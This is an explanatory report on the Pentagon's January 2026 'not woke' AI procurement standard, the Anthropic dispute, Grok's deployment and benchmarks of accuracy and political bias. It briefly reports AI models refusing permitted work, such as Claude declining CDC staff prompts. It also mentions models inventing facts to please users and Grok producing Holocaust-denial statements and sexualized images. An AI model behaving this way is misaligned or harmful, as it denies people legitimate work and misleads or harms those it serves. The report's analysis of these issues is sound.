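# Hegseth's January 2026 "not woke" standard for military AI models

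## The Pentagon's AI suppliers and rules before January 2026

On 12 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, gave a speech at SpaceX's Starbase site in Texas about the artificial intelligence (AI) models that the military buys. He rejected models "that won't allow you to fight wars" and wanted systems that work "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to AP's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech*. He added that the Pentagon's "AI will not be woke", and he also asked for factual accuracy and relevance to the mission. A memorandum dated 9 January had given the department's buyers similar instructions. By the end of February the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and had until then been the only AI developer approved for classified military networks.

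The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, had followed a set of ethical principles for AI since 2020. By January 2026, it also had contracts with four leading AI developers and was subject to a six-month-old presidential order against "woke AI."

### Refusals and usage policies

The products at issue are large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train an LLM on enormous amounts of text until it can recognize patterns in language and produce humanlike writing. With access to other software, it can also carry out tasks with little supervision, such as writing and running code. An LLM generates its answers by sampling from probabilities. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the company's lawsuit against the government,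 the same prompt may therefore produce different responses each time, and any of them may be wrong.

Developers limit what customers do with a model in two ways, and the difference between them is central to much of the later dispute. During training, a developer can teach the model to decline certain requests, so that the software itself issues a refusal when someone makes one. A developer can also set a usage policy, which is a written list of things that customers agree not to do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for instance, applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including those who reach Claude through a cloud provider or a reseller.

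The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described both limits in the commercial version of Claude, plus automatic safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes interrupt it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has far fewer of these controls. Its monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot change what the model does. The court called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

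A model can refuse work that its developer supports. In 2025, staff at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the commercial version of Claude, and it refused some of their prompts. After learning of the problem, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A model can also do work that its developer forbids. Claude Gov's usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, but if an analyst had tried it and the model had complied, nothing in the software would have alerted Anthropic.

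### The ethical principles of 2020

The Pentagon wrote its first general rules for AI before LLMs were sold as office tools. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a committee that advises the defense secretary, proposed five principles, and the department adopted them in slightly different words in February 2020. AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. *A Closer Look*, from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's AI office, stated that the principles covered both combat and non-combat functions.

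The "responsible" principle, as adopted in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, commits Department of Defense personnel to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and leaves them answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI. In *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board argued that AI systems are tools without legal or moral agency, so somebody must answer for them at every stage. Before a war, the officials who design, buy and test a system are responsible. During a war, commanders and operators are responsible, but they can only answer for a decision if they have had suitable training and information about how the system behaves. Afterward, military law deals with individual violations, and international law holds the United States itself to account.

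Three of the other principles concern engineering. Relevant staff must understand how a system works and be able to audit it (traceable). Each system must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test it within those uses (reliable). Operators must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways (governable). "Responsible AI" became the department's umbrella term for all of this, until Hegseth redefined it in January 2026.

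The "equitable" principle is the easiest to mistake for a political one. The Board deliberately avoided the more usual word "fair", citing a Pentagon mantra that "fights should not be fair". It worried mainly about errors that would affect the military's own people, such as software that learns from old promotion records and repeats any bias in them. It thought the principle might matter more outside combat than in it. The Board also held that "not all bias is bad", and it wanted systems "appropriately biased to target certain adversarial combatants more successfully" while sparing civilians. It came closer to what the Trump administration later attacked when it allowed that identical treatment may not be enough for protected groups. The text that the department adopted contains none of this argument and promises only "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".

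All five principles are promises by the department about its own conduct. They do not regulate suppliers' opinions or address whether suppliers may attach conditions to their products.

### Four suppliers, one of them on classified networks

Anthropic began adapting those conditions for the government in 2024. That June, *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contractual exceptions to the company's usage policy that let carefully selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Five months later, Anthropic and the data-analysis company Palantir announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services that brought Claude to classified networks through Palantir's platform for defense and intelligence customers. The platform already had Pentagon accreditation at Impact Level 6. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), this level allows cloud systems to hold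 material up to one level below top secret.

The department had been using Claude Gov, which Anthropic built using feedback from government customers, since March 2025. Anthropic advertised in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Claude Gov can analyze top-secret documents, and a government addendum to the usage policy lifted some civilian restrictions. By January 2026 the military version of the policy permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, as it had from the start.

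The Pentagon appears to have had no objection to those restrictions for a long time. While they were in place, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then granted the company a top secret facility clearance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the department had not treated the restrictions as a security risk before the 2026 dispute.

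The Pentagon expanded its group of AI suppliers on 14 July 2025, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contract awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", chains of tasks that a model carries out largely by itself, for combat, intelligence and office work. The early work was modest. Anthropic said its agreement was to identify possible uses and eventually design a prototype. The choice of xAI, Elon Musk's company, surprised some observers. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025) pointed out that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had recently been in the news for promoting Nazi ideology.

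The four suppliers' contracts looked alike, but their access to classified networks differed. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, claimed that it was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. AP likewise reported that Anthropic was the first to win approval for the military's classified networks, and that the other three companies were still working only in unclassified settings in February 2026. Anthropic, which would later turn down Hegseth's terms, was therefore the hardest supplier for the Pentagon to replace.

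### Executive Order 14319

On 23 July 2025, nine days after the contracts, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order uses the word "woke" only in its title. Trump's stated target was "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models. His main example was diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which he called "one of the most pervasive and destructive of these ideologies".

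Trump defined DEI in AI broadly, to include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's outputs, and discriminating on either ground. His definition also covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. He gave three examples without naming a company. He said one model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures, a description that fits images Google's Gemini produced in February 2024. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third had produced an answer saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

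The binding part of the order is narrower than its preamble. Agencies may buy only LLMs whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** LLMs "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis. They must give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and they must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
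- **Ideological neutrality.** LLMs must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs, unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

The exception at the end allowed a developer to build an ideological judgment into a model, provided that it did not hide the fact. Trump told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and purchasing, to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about such judgments. They could do this, for example, by disclosing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user types a word. As a penalty for breaking the rules, a vendor would have to pay for removing the model if an agency gave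 it time to fix a violation and then ended the contract.

Trump also left room for military exemptions by instructing OMB to "make exceptions as appropriate for the use of LLMs in national security systems". Under federal law, that category includes classified systems and those used in intelligence, weapons or the command of forces, but generally excludes routine administrative software.

### GenAI.mil and memo M-26-04

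The Pentagon's biggest AI deployment of 2025 was for routine administrative work. On 9 December it opened GenAI.mil, an internal platform for commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. Google Cloud (2025) put the number of potential users at three million civilian and military personnel. Hegseth introduced the platform to all of them by email. According to an account published by Joint Base San Antonio, that email and posters around the Pentagon assured staff that the tool was legitimate.

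In the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), Hegseth spoke of "pushing all of our chips in on artificial intelligence as a fighting force." Google's examples of what staff might do on the platform were less martial, and included summarizing policy handbooks and drawing up compliance checklists. GenAI.mil was cleared for Impact Level 5, which allows sensitive but unclassified information. The department promised more models. It had been negotiating with Anthropic since the fall to add Claude, and the disagreement over usage restrictions began in those talks.

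Two days after the launch came OMB's instructions for carrying out Trump's order, three weeks past the deadline he had set. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum numbered M-26-04, told agencies to judge a model mainly from its vendor's paperwork. Every vendor has to supply at least these items:

- an acceptable use policy, which is another name for a usage policy;
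- a model, system or data card, a summary document that typically covers training, known risks and test scores;
- guidance for users, such as tutorials;
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the two principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may ask how the developer trained the model, what its filters block, and whether the developer changed anything to comply with a foreign government's regulations. It may also request results from bias tests, such as those that use matching pairs of prompts on political topics. But Vought did not set a passing score or prescribe a government test.

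His requirements cover every solicitation or order for an LLM issued after 11 December 2025. Agencies should amend existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and before using any option to extend them. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. The July 2025 contracts with the four developers fell under the softer rule for existing agreements, and the arrangement that brought Gemini to GenAI.mil two days before the memo presumably did too.

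Vought's memo covered the military departments but exempted national security systems, though it encouraged agencies to apply it to them "to the extent practicable". The binding rules most likely covered an assistant that summarizes handbooks on GenAI.mil, but they did not cover Claude on a classified network, so the federal rules on "woke AI" were weakest for the models closest to combat. For national security systems, Vought referred agencies to existing policies, including the Pentagon's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and its directive on autonomous weapons.

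### What "woke AI" meant by the end of 2025

By then, contract clauses addressed "woke AI", although the term's meaning had already begun to change. For Trump, it mainly concerned how models handle race and sex. When Vought restated the neutrality principle, he dropped the words "such as DEI", leaving a ban on favoring any ideological dogma. He also said that neutrality would matter less than truthfulness for some tools, such as one that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

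Critics disagreed about what the order did. In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation read it as a prohibition on models that "incorporate or promote" concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. That goes further than the order's two principles, which still allow a model to explain systemic racism to anyone who asks. But the reading is plausible, since Trump's definition of DEI includes the mere "incorporation" of those concepts, and a cautious vendor might well train its model to avoid them.

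In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Merve Hickok (2026) welcomed the goal of neutral AI but doubted that the administration meant it. She argued that buyers need independent testing because bias is inherent in the data and design of all AI systems, but Vought had let vendors evaluate themselves and had been lenient with existing contracts. Her main example was Grok. A coalition that included her organization had warned OMB that the model was "neither objective nor neutral", noting that it had talked of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points, yet the government kept expanding its use. If her examples are right, they are hard to reconcile with any reading of a truth-seeking rule, and they suggest that officials were applying the rule only to bias from one political direction.

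Neither side was yet using "woke" to describe a supplier's limits on military work. Trump's second example involves a refusal, so a model that declined a request for ideological reasons was already suspect, but a contract term against autonomous weapons was not. The first document M-26-04 requires from a vendor is the developer's list of forbidden uses, and Vought described such policies as a normal part of the product. A month later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's buyers to write contracts that would override these policies.

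## What Hegseth said and ordered in January 2026

Most of the January speech was about speed. Hegseth complained that the Pentagon had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its rivals ran an arms race, according to the Department of War transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. He put Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of the department's technology offices, and he listed six "new rules" for AI. The first four covered speed, bureaucratic obstacles, computing power and hiring, and the sixth covered access to data. The fifth, which Hegseth introduced as a clarification of "responsible AI", set the standard for choosing models.

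That evening the Pentagon released three memos from Hegseth, as Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. In one of them, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he turned the fifth rule into orders. The six-page memo is dated 9 January, three days before the speech, and its deadlines run from that date.

### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

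Hegseth told an audience of SpaceX employees and Pentagon officials that the days of "equitable AI" were gone, along with other "social justice infusions" that "constrain and confuse" the military's use of AI. He said responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" and within the laws that govern the department.

The 2020 definition mostly required people to exercise judgment over AI and answer for the results. Hegseth's version concerns the truth of a model's answers, the security of the system and the law. He rejected the "equitable" principle by name, although the department had adopted it during Trump's first term and it called only for minimizing unintended bias. He did not mention the traceable, reliable and governable principles.

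Hegseth then said the department would not employ AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". It would judge models "on this standard alone", which required them to be "factually accurate, mission relevant, without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He added that the department's AI "will not be woke" and that the department was building systems for war, "not chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge".

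Hegseth defined none of the three criteria and gave no example of a model that failed one. His closest explanation of "woke" was the faculty lounge remark. Two official accounts of the speech explained the standard in terms of social issues. The Department of War's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promised to "eradicate woke DEI from our AI capabilities". *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, by the Pentagon news writer Lopez, described responsible AI as AI built for warfighting and not for advancing a social or political ideology. Neither account mentioned suppliers' usage policies, the subject of the order that mattered most to AI companies.

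### Two demands, with owners and deadlines

That order is in a paragraph of the January memo that Hegseth headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He made two demands there that are easy to mistake for one.

Hegseth wrote that the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with their ability to respond truthfully. Tuning is the further training that turns a raw LLM into a usable assistant by rewarding some kinds of answers and discouraging others. Developers tune every commercial chatbot, so the ban cannot sensibly cover all tuning. Read literally, it excludes a model only if the tuning was ideological and also made the model's answers less truthful.

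Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A model that answered every question truthfully could still fail this requirement if its developer's terms ruled out some lawful use, and a model sold without any restrictions could still give slanted answers.

Hegseth assigned each demand to an official and set a date for it. Two other orders in the memo have no dates but also affect which models the Pentagon buys and how it may use them.

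| Order | Official responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Establish benchmarks for model objectivity as "a primary procurement criterion" | CDAO | 90 days (9 April 2026) |
| Put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | 180 days (8 July 2026) |
| Arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, also "a primary procurement criterion" | CDAO | None |
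| Bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo | CDAO | None |

In the speech, Hegseth announced Cameron Stanley's appointment as the new CDAO. Michael Duffey, the under secretary who oversees purchasing, was responsible for the contract clause. Defense One's early report, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), wrongly assigned that task to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael. DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026) named the correct office.

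Both demands went further than the rules the White House had issued in December. Vought had exempted national security systems from the Unbiased AI Principles and had asked agencies to amend existing contracts only where practicable. Hegseth's ban on ideological tuning covered classified models as well as office assistants, and he wanted the new clause in "any" AI contract, with no exception for those the department had already signed. He cited Executive Order 14179, on American dominance in AI, as his authority, rather than Trump's later order on "woke AI".

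Changing a signed contract normally requires both parties to agree, but Hegseth did not tell his buyers what to do if a supplier refused the clause.

### Where the speech and the memo differ

The speech and the memo differ most in how they use the word "ideological". In the speech, Hegseth objected to "ideological constraints" on lawful military use. In the memo, he applied the word to tuning but not to usage policies, and he objected to any usage policy constraint that "may" limit a lawful application.

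A developer might forbid the military to let its model control weapons because the model makes too many mistakes. The developer could argue that this limit meets the standard in the speech, since the reason for it is an engineering one. That argument would fail under the memo, which makes a supplier's motive irrelevant. The memo contains the actual orders, so its wording matters more than the speech's, and "not woke" poorly describes what it requires from suppliers.

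Neither of the memo's demands clearly covers refusals, though Hegseth seems to condemn them in his speech. A model that "won't allow you to fight wars" sounds like one that declines to help plan an attack. But a refusal is not an untrue answer, and it can come from a model's training even when the usage policy permits the work. The "any lawful use" clause would allow the Pentagon to request such help, but it would not by itself make the model comply.

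Hegseth's phrase "on this standard alone" is also missing from the memo, which makes objectivity "a" primary criterion and speed of delivery another. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, advised contractors to expect new evaluation standards built around 30-day deployment, objectivity and the "any lawful use" language. On that reading, a supplier with a truthful and unrestricted model could still lose a contract because its newest version would reach the military too late.

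Mission relevance, by contrast, has no order of its own. The closest is an instruction to the CDAO to measure how much staff use each AI system and how it affects their missions. Hegseth wanted future funding decisions to rest mainly on those measurements. But they cover only systems already in use, so they would be little help to a buyer choosing between models the department has never tried.

### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

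In a passage headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that in military AI "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This sentence worried AI safety researchers more than anything he said about wokeness. He used almost the same words at Starbase and specified that he meant the risks to US national security.

In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned model might invent facts to please the user, or complete a task in a way nobody wanted. Hegseth did not define the term. The mildest reading of his sentence is hard to dispute, because no developer can promise perfect alignment and a military that insisted on it would never field an LLM. But he ranked the two risks the same way for every use, and the balance surely depends on the job. A model that misreads a policy handbook wastes a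 few hours of someone's time, while an error in a list of targets can kill people.

His other orders make the mild reading less convincing. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials had to eliminate "blockers", and he created a board with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. That power presumably extends to the 2020 ethical principles, which are only department policy. Yet he also ordered a new test, the objectivity benchmark, which would itself take time.

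Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, pointed out that Congress's December 2025 defense law, by contrast, requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems for, among other things, "compliance with ethical principles". Hegseth's board cannot waive a statute, but Kraus expected the department might carry out the requirement less cautiously than its text suggests, because the strategy was much more tolerant of risk.

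Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objected that the department would now measure success by how fast it adopted new technology, not by reliability or performance. This overstates the case a little, since Hegseth also asked for measures of mission impact and quick feedback from operators. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026), two National Defense University scholars giving their own views, accepted that rivals' progress puts real pressure on the United States to hurry. They warned that this pressure can leave an institution with little patience for deep evaluation, and they wanted commanders to remain responsible for decisions that AI influences.

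By the summer, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) had reported in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that nobody at the Pentagon could independently evaluate LLMs on the necessary scale, though they agreed that many of the old barriers had needed to go. The office that had taken on this work in practice had lost staff, and Hegseth had cut the department's main operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. A single security authorization could still take 12 to 18 months, compared with his 30-day target for a new model. Kane and Chaudhry also argued that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because troops stop using systems that they do not trust.

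### Anthropic as the intended target

At Starbase, Hegseth did not say which models would not let the military fight. He thanked Google and xAI but did not name Anthropic or OpenAI, the other two companies with contracts from July 2025.

Four days later, Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), reported in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* that Hegseth had been referring specifically to Anthropic, according to a person familiar with the secretary's thinking. Two people described growing tension between the company and the military over the previous weeks. Anthropic declined to comment.

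The claim about Hegseth's intention rests on one anonymous source, but it fits the circumstances, because Anthropic and the department had already disagreed over the company's usage policy during their talks. In a September article for Fortune, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ...*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) treated Anthropic as the target without qualification but offered no new source.

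If Hegseth did mean Anthropic, he was exaggerating. The company already let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, and its model ran on classified military networks. Its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare did restrict things a military might lawfully want to do, but they fell far short of preventing it from fighting.

The dispute between Anthropic and the military, as Albergotti reported it, had little to do with DEI. Anthropic felt responsible for making sure that nobody pushed its models beyond their abilities, especially in operations that could kill people. Some people there feared that the military would trust the models too much, too soon. The military held that it should decide how to use an AI model, just as it does with any weapon it buys, and an administration official said that Anthropic's wish to control specific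 uses went too far.

### The Grok announcement

Hegseth also announced in the speech that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil and "go live later this month". He said the world's leading models would soon be on every network in the department, including classified ones.

The department had already signed the agreement with xAI on 22 December, so the news was older than Hegseth made it sound. The date comes from the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, which also promised staff "real-time global insights" from Musk's social network, X. The department did not launch Grok on GenAI.mil until 31 August, together with ChatGPT, as Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

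The timing caused most of the immediate anger. In the days before the speech, Grok had been at the center of an international scandal for making sexualized images of real people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked it, and Britain's online safety regulator announced an investigation on the day of the speech, Michigan Public reported in *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's problems.

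J.B. Branch of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the decision "a national security disgrace". He argued in the group's statement, *Grok's Record of Sexual Exploitation and Ongoing International Investigations Should Disqualify It*, that a system without basic safeguards against sexual exploitation and extremism should not handle classified or sensitive data. Six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth on 9 February (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). They asked whether the department had reviewed Grok's record before the speech and whether it had compared Grok with other models. They also asked who outside the Pentagon would see what staff typed into Grok, since SpaceX, itself a defense contractor, had just acquired xAI.

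The January standard does not address part of this criticism. Hegseth said that the department would judge models on accuracy, relevance and freedom from ideological constraints "alone", and a model that produces sexual images of real people does not obviously fail on any of the three. But the senators also recalled that in 2025 Grok had produced statements doubting that the Nazis killed six million Jews, which is factually inaccurate on any reasonable reading. Hegseth nevertheless promised to deploy Grok almost three months before his own objectivity benchmark was due.

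Hegseth's choice of partners also shows how loosely he used "woke". Musk had marketed Grok as the alternative to "woke AI" from rivals such as Gemini, and one example in Trump's order closely matched images Gemini had produced. Yet Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, and Hegseth praised Google for putting it there.

### The department's case and the early objections

The department defended the change on practical grounds. An official told Albergotti that troops needed models that would give them "decision superiority" in battle, the ability to make better decisions faster than an enemy. Mieke Eoyang, who worked on cyber policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, lent this some support when she told Politico that public AI models may be unsuitable for the military because their safeguards discourage violence, and planning for lethal force is part of the military's mission. Albergotti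 added that inventors have never fully controlled what others do with their inventions, and that the alternative is to rely on the law, shaky as that can seem.

Much of the early praise from defense experts was for other parts of the plan. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) saw the strategy's seven showcase projects as a plausible way to get ahead of China through faster learning, but warned that the plan could fail in execution. Mike Brown, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, was "very enthused" about the reorganization, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*. In the same article, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute approved of treating AI as a basic technology like electricity, but wanted to see how the military would check that a model's results were accurate enough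 to act on.

Critics focused on how much the new standard left to the law. Defense One read the contract clause as requiring AI to meet only the legal standard that applies to any use of force, with no stricter rule for autonomous weapons. Hegseth had also kept the department's stated preference for human control over such weapons, and the magazine feared that commanders would interpret the combination in different ways or ignore the preference. A Biden-era framework from 2024 had barred national security agencies from using AI to automate the launch of nuclear weapons or to violate constitutional rights, but Michigan Public could not establish whether it still applied. Its status matters because a contract that allows any lawful use removes the supplier's own prohibitions as a second barrier.

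The objectivity requirement also drew criticism from the political right. Mark Dalton, who directs technology policy at a free-market think tank, wrote in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* that it "conflates legitimate technical needs with political positioning". He seems to have misread "any lawful use" as letting contractors do as they liked with intelligence data, whereas Hegseth was writing about limits on the military's use of their models. Dalton's criticism of the benchmark was stronger. He agreed that military AI needs to be accurate, but considered 90 days unrealistic for such a difficult problem. He suggested, in effect, that a benchmark can compare a model's answer with an established fact, but that it is much less clear what "objective" means when an officer asks what an adversary intends to do or which target to strike first.

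## Factual accuracy and objectivity as tests of a model

Hegseth used "factually accurate" and "objectively truthful" as if they were a single requirement, and he left the CDAO to work out a test. The two phrases cover at least four properties of a model: it gives correct answers, admits when it does not know, treats opposing political views alike, and resists attempts by its developer to quietly slant its answers toward a point of view. The Unbiased AI Principles touch on all four, but researchers measure each one differently, and a model that does well on one can do badly on another.

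### Correct answers and admitted ignorance

The usual test of accuracy is a long list of questions with known answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built one of the largest, *AA-Omniscience*, at the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent drafted the questions from authoritative publications and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each model answers from memory, without web access, and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model marks every answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

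Jackson and colleagues turn those four counts into three scores:

- accuracy, which is correct answers divided by all questions;
- hallucination rate, which is incorrect answers divided by all the questions that the model did not get right;
- a net score, which is correct answers minus incorrect ones, per 100 questions.

The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. An invented example shows how much the choice of score matters. Two models face the same 100 questions. Model A answers 90 and gets 72 right, while Model B answers 60 and gets 57 right.

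| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72 | 57 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 3 |
| Declined | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy (correct out of 100) | 72% | 57% |
| Correct when it answers | 80% | 95% |
| Hallucination rate | 64% | 7% |
| Net score | 54 | 54 |

"Factually accurate" could describe either model. Model A is more accurate overall, while Model B is more reliable when it answers. A has 15 more right answers than B and also 15 more wrong ones, so their net scores tie when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one. B scores higher if the penalty is larger. An analyst who will check everything anyway might prefer A, but an officer who has to act on the answer at once should want B.

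Models with the same accuracy can have different hallucination rates. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. Claude Opus 4.1 got slightly fewer answers right (36%) but had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that scored zero by declining every question would have come fourth. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 54% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that it usually gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one.

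Scores have risen a great deal since. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). These figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions, so when the model does not give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis board, the leader at 1% was MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably knew little and presumably declined nearly every question it could not answer.

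These results bear on Hickok's objection that LLMs have no mechanism for determining what is factual and only reproduce patterns in their training data. She was right that a model working from memory does not check its answers against the world. But the hallucination rate of Google's models fell from 88% to 4% in about a year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Google changed its models and Artificial Analysis changed some of the questions. Still, a model that declines nearly all the questions it would have got wrong must have some usable information about the limits of its knowledge.

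Declining to answer is a crude way to express doubt, and an intelligence officer would often prefer a probability. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, testers ask for a probability with each answer, group the answers by that probability, and count the correct ones in each group. If a model gives 100 answers a 90% probability and only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Testers can also give each answer a penalty called the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The penalty for an answer given at 90% is 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

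A model that guesses at every yes-or-no question and assigns each guess a 50% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated but useless, so a benchmark for the Pentagon would need to measure both calibration and knowledge. It would also need its own questions, because the Artificial Analysis test has no military section.

### Political even-handedness

Questions with an answer key do little to reveal political slant, because an answer can be slanted even if every statement in it is true. The most widely cited tests of slant therefore compare how a model responds to people on different sides of an argument.

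OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test of the company's own models. OpenAI created about 500 prompts by phrasing each of 100 topics in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. On border policy, one version included the phrase "racist border militarization" and another began "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

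OpenAI scored its models for political bias from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal prompts produced more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias, but few of those conversations were about politics. OpenAI wrote the standard, supplied the grader and tested no competitor's model, so the results cannot help a buyer choose between suppliers.

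Anthropic compared suppliers' models a month later, using paired prompts. A tester writes the same request from each side of a disputed topic, such as asking for one essay in favor of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one in favor of the Republicans'. The model answers each request separately, and a grader compares the two answers for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported results for 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95% and 94%, and GPT-5 89%.

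Anthropic used Claude as the grader, which looks like a conflict of interest, but Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs when GPT-5 graded a sample. Human graders agreed on 85% in a similar exercise. A bigger problem is that Claude and Grok ran with their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledged that a system prompt can make an appreciable difference.

In May 2026, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the University of California, Berkeley, tested newer models on Anthropic's questions. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude, Gemini and GPT each scored 90% or 91%, while Grok 4.3 scored 53%.

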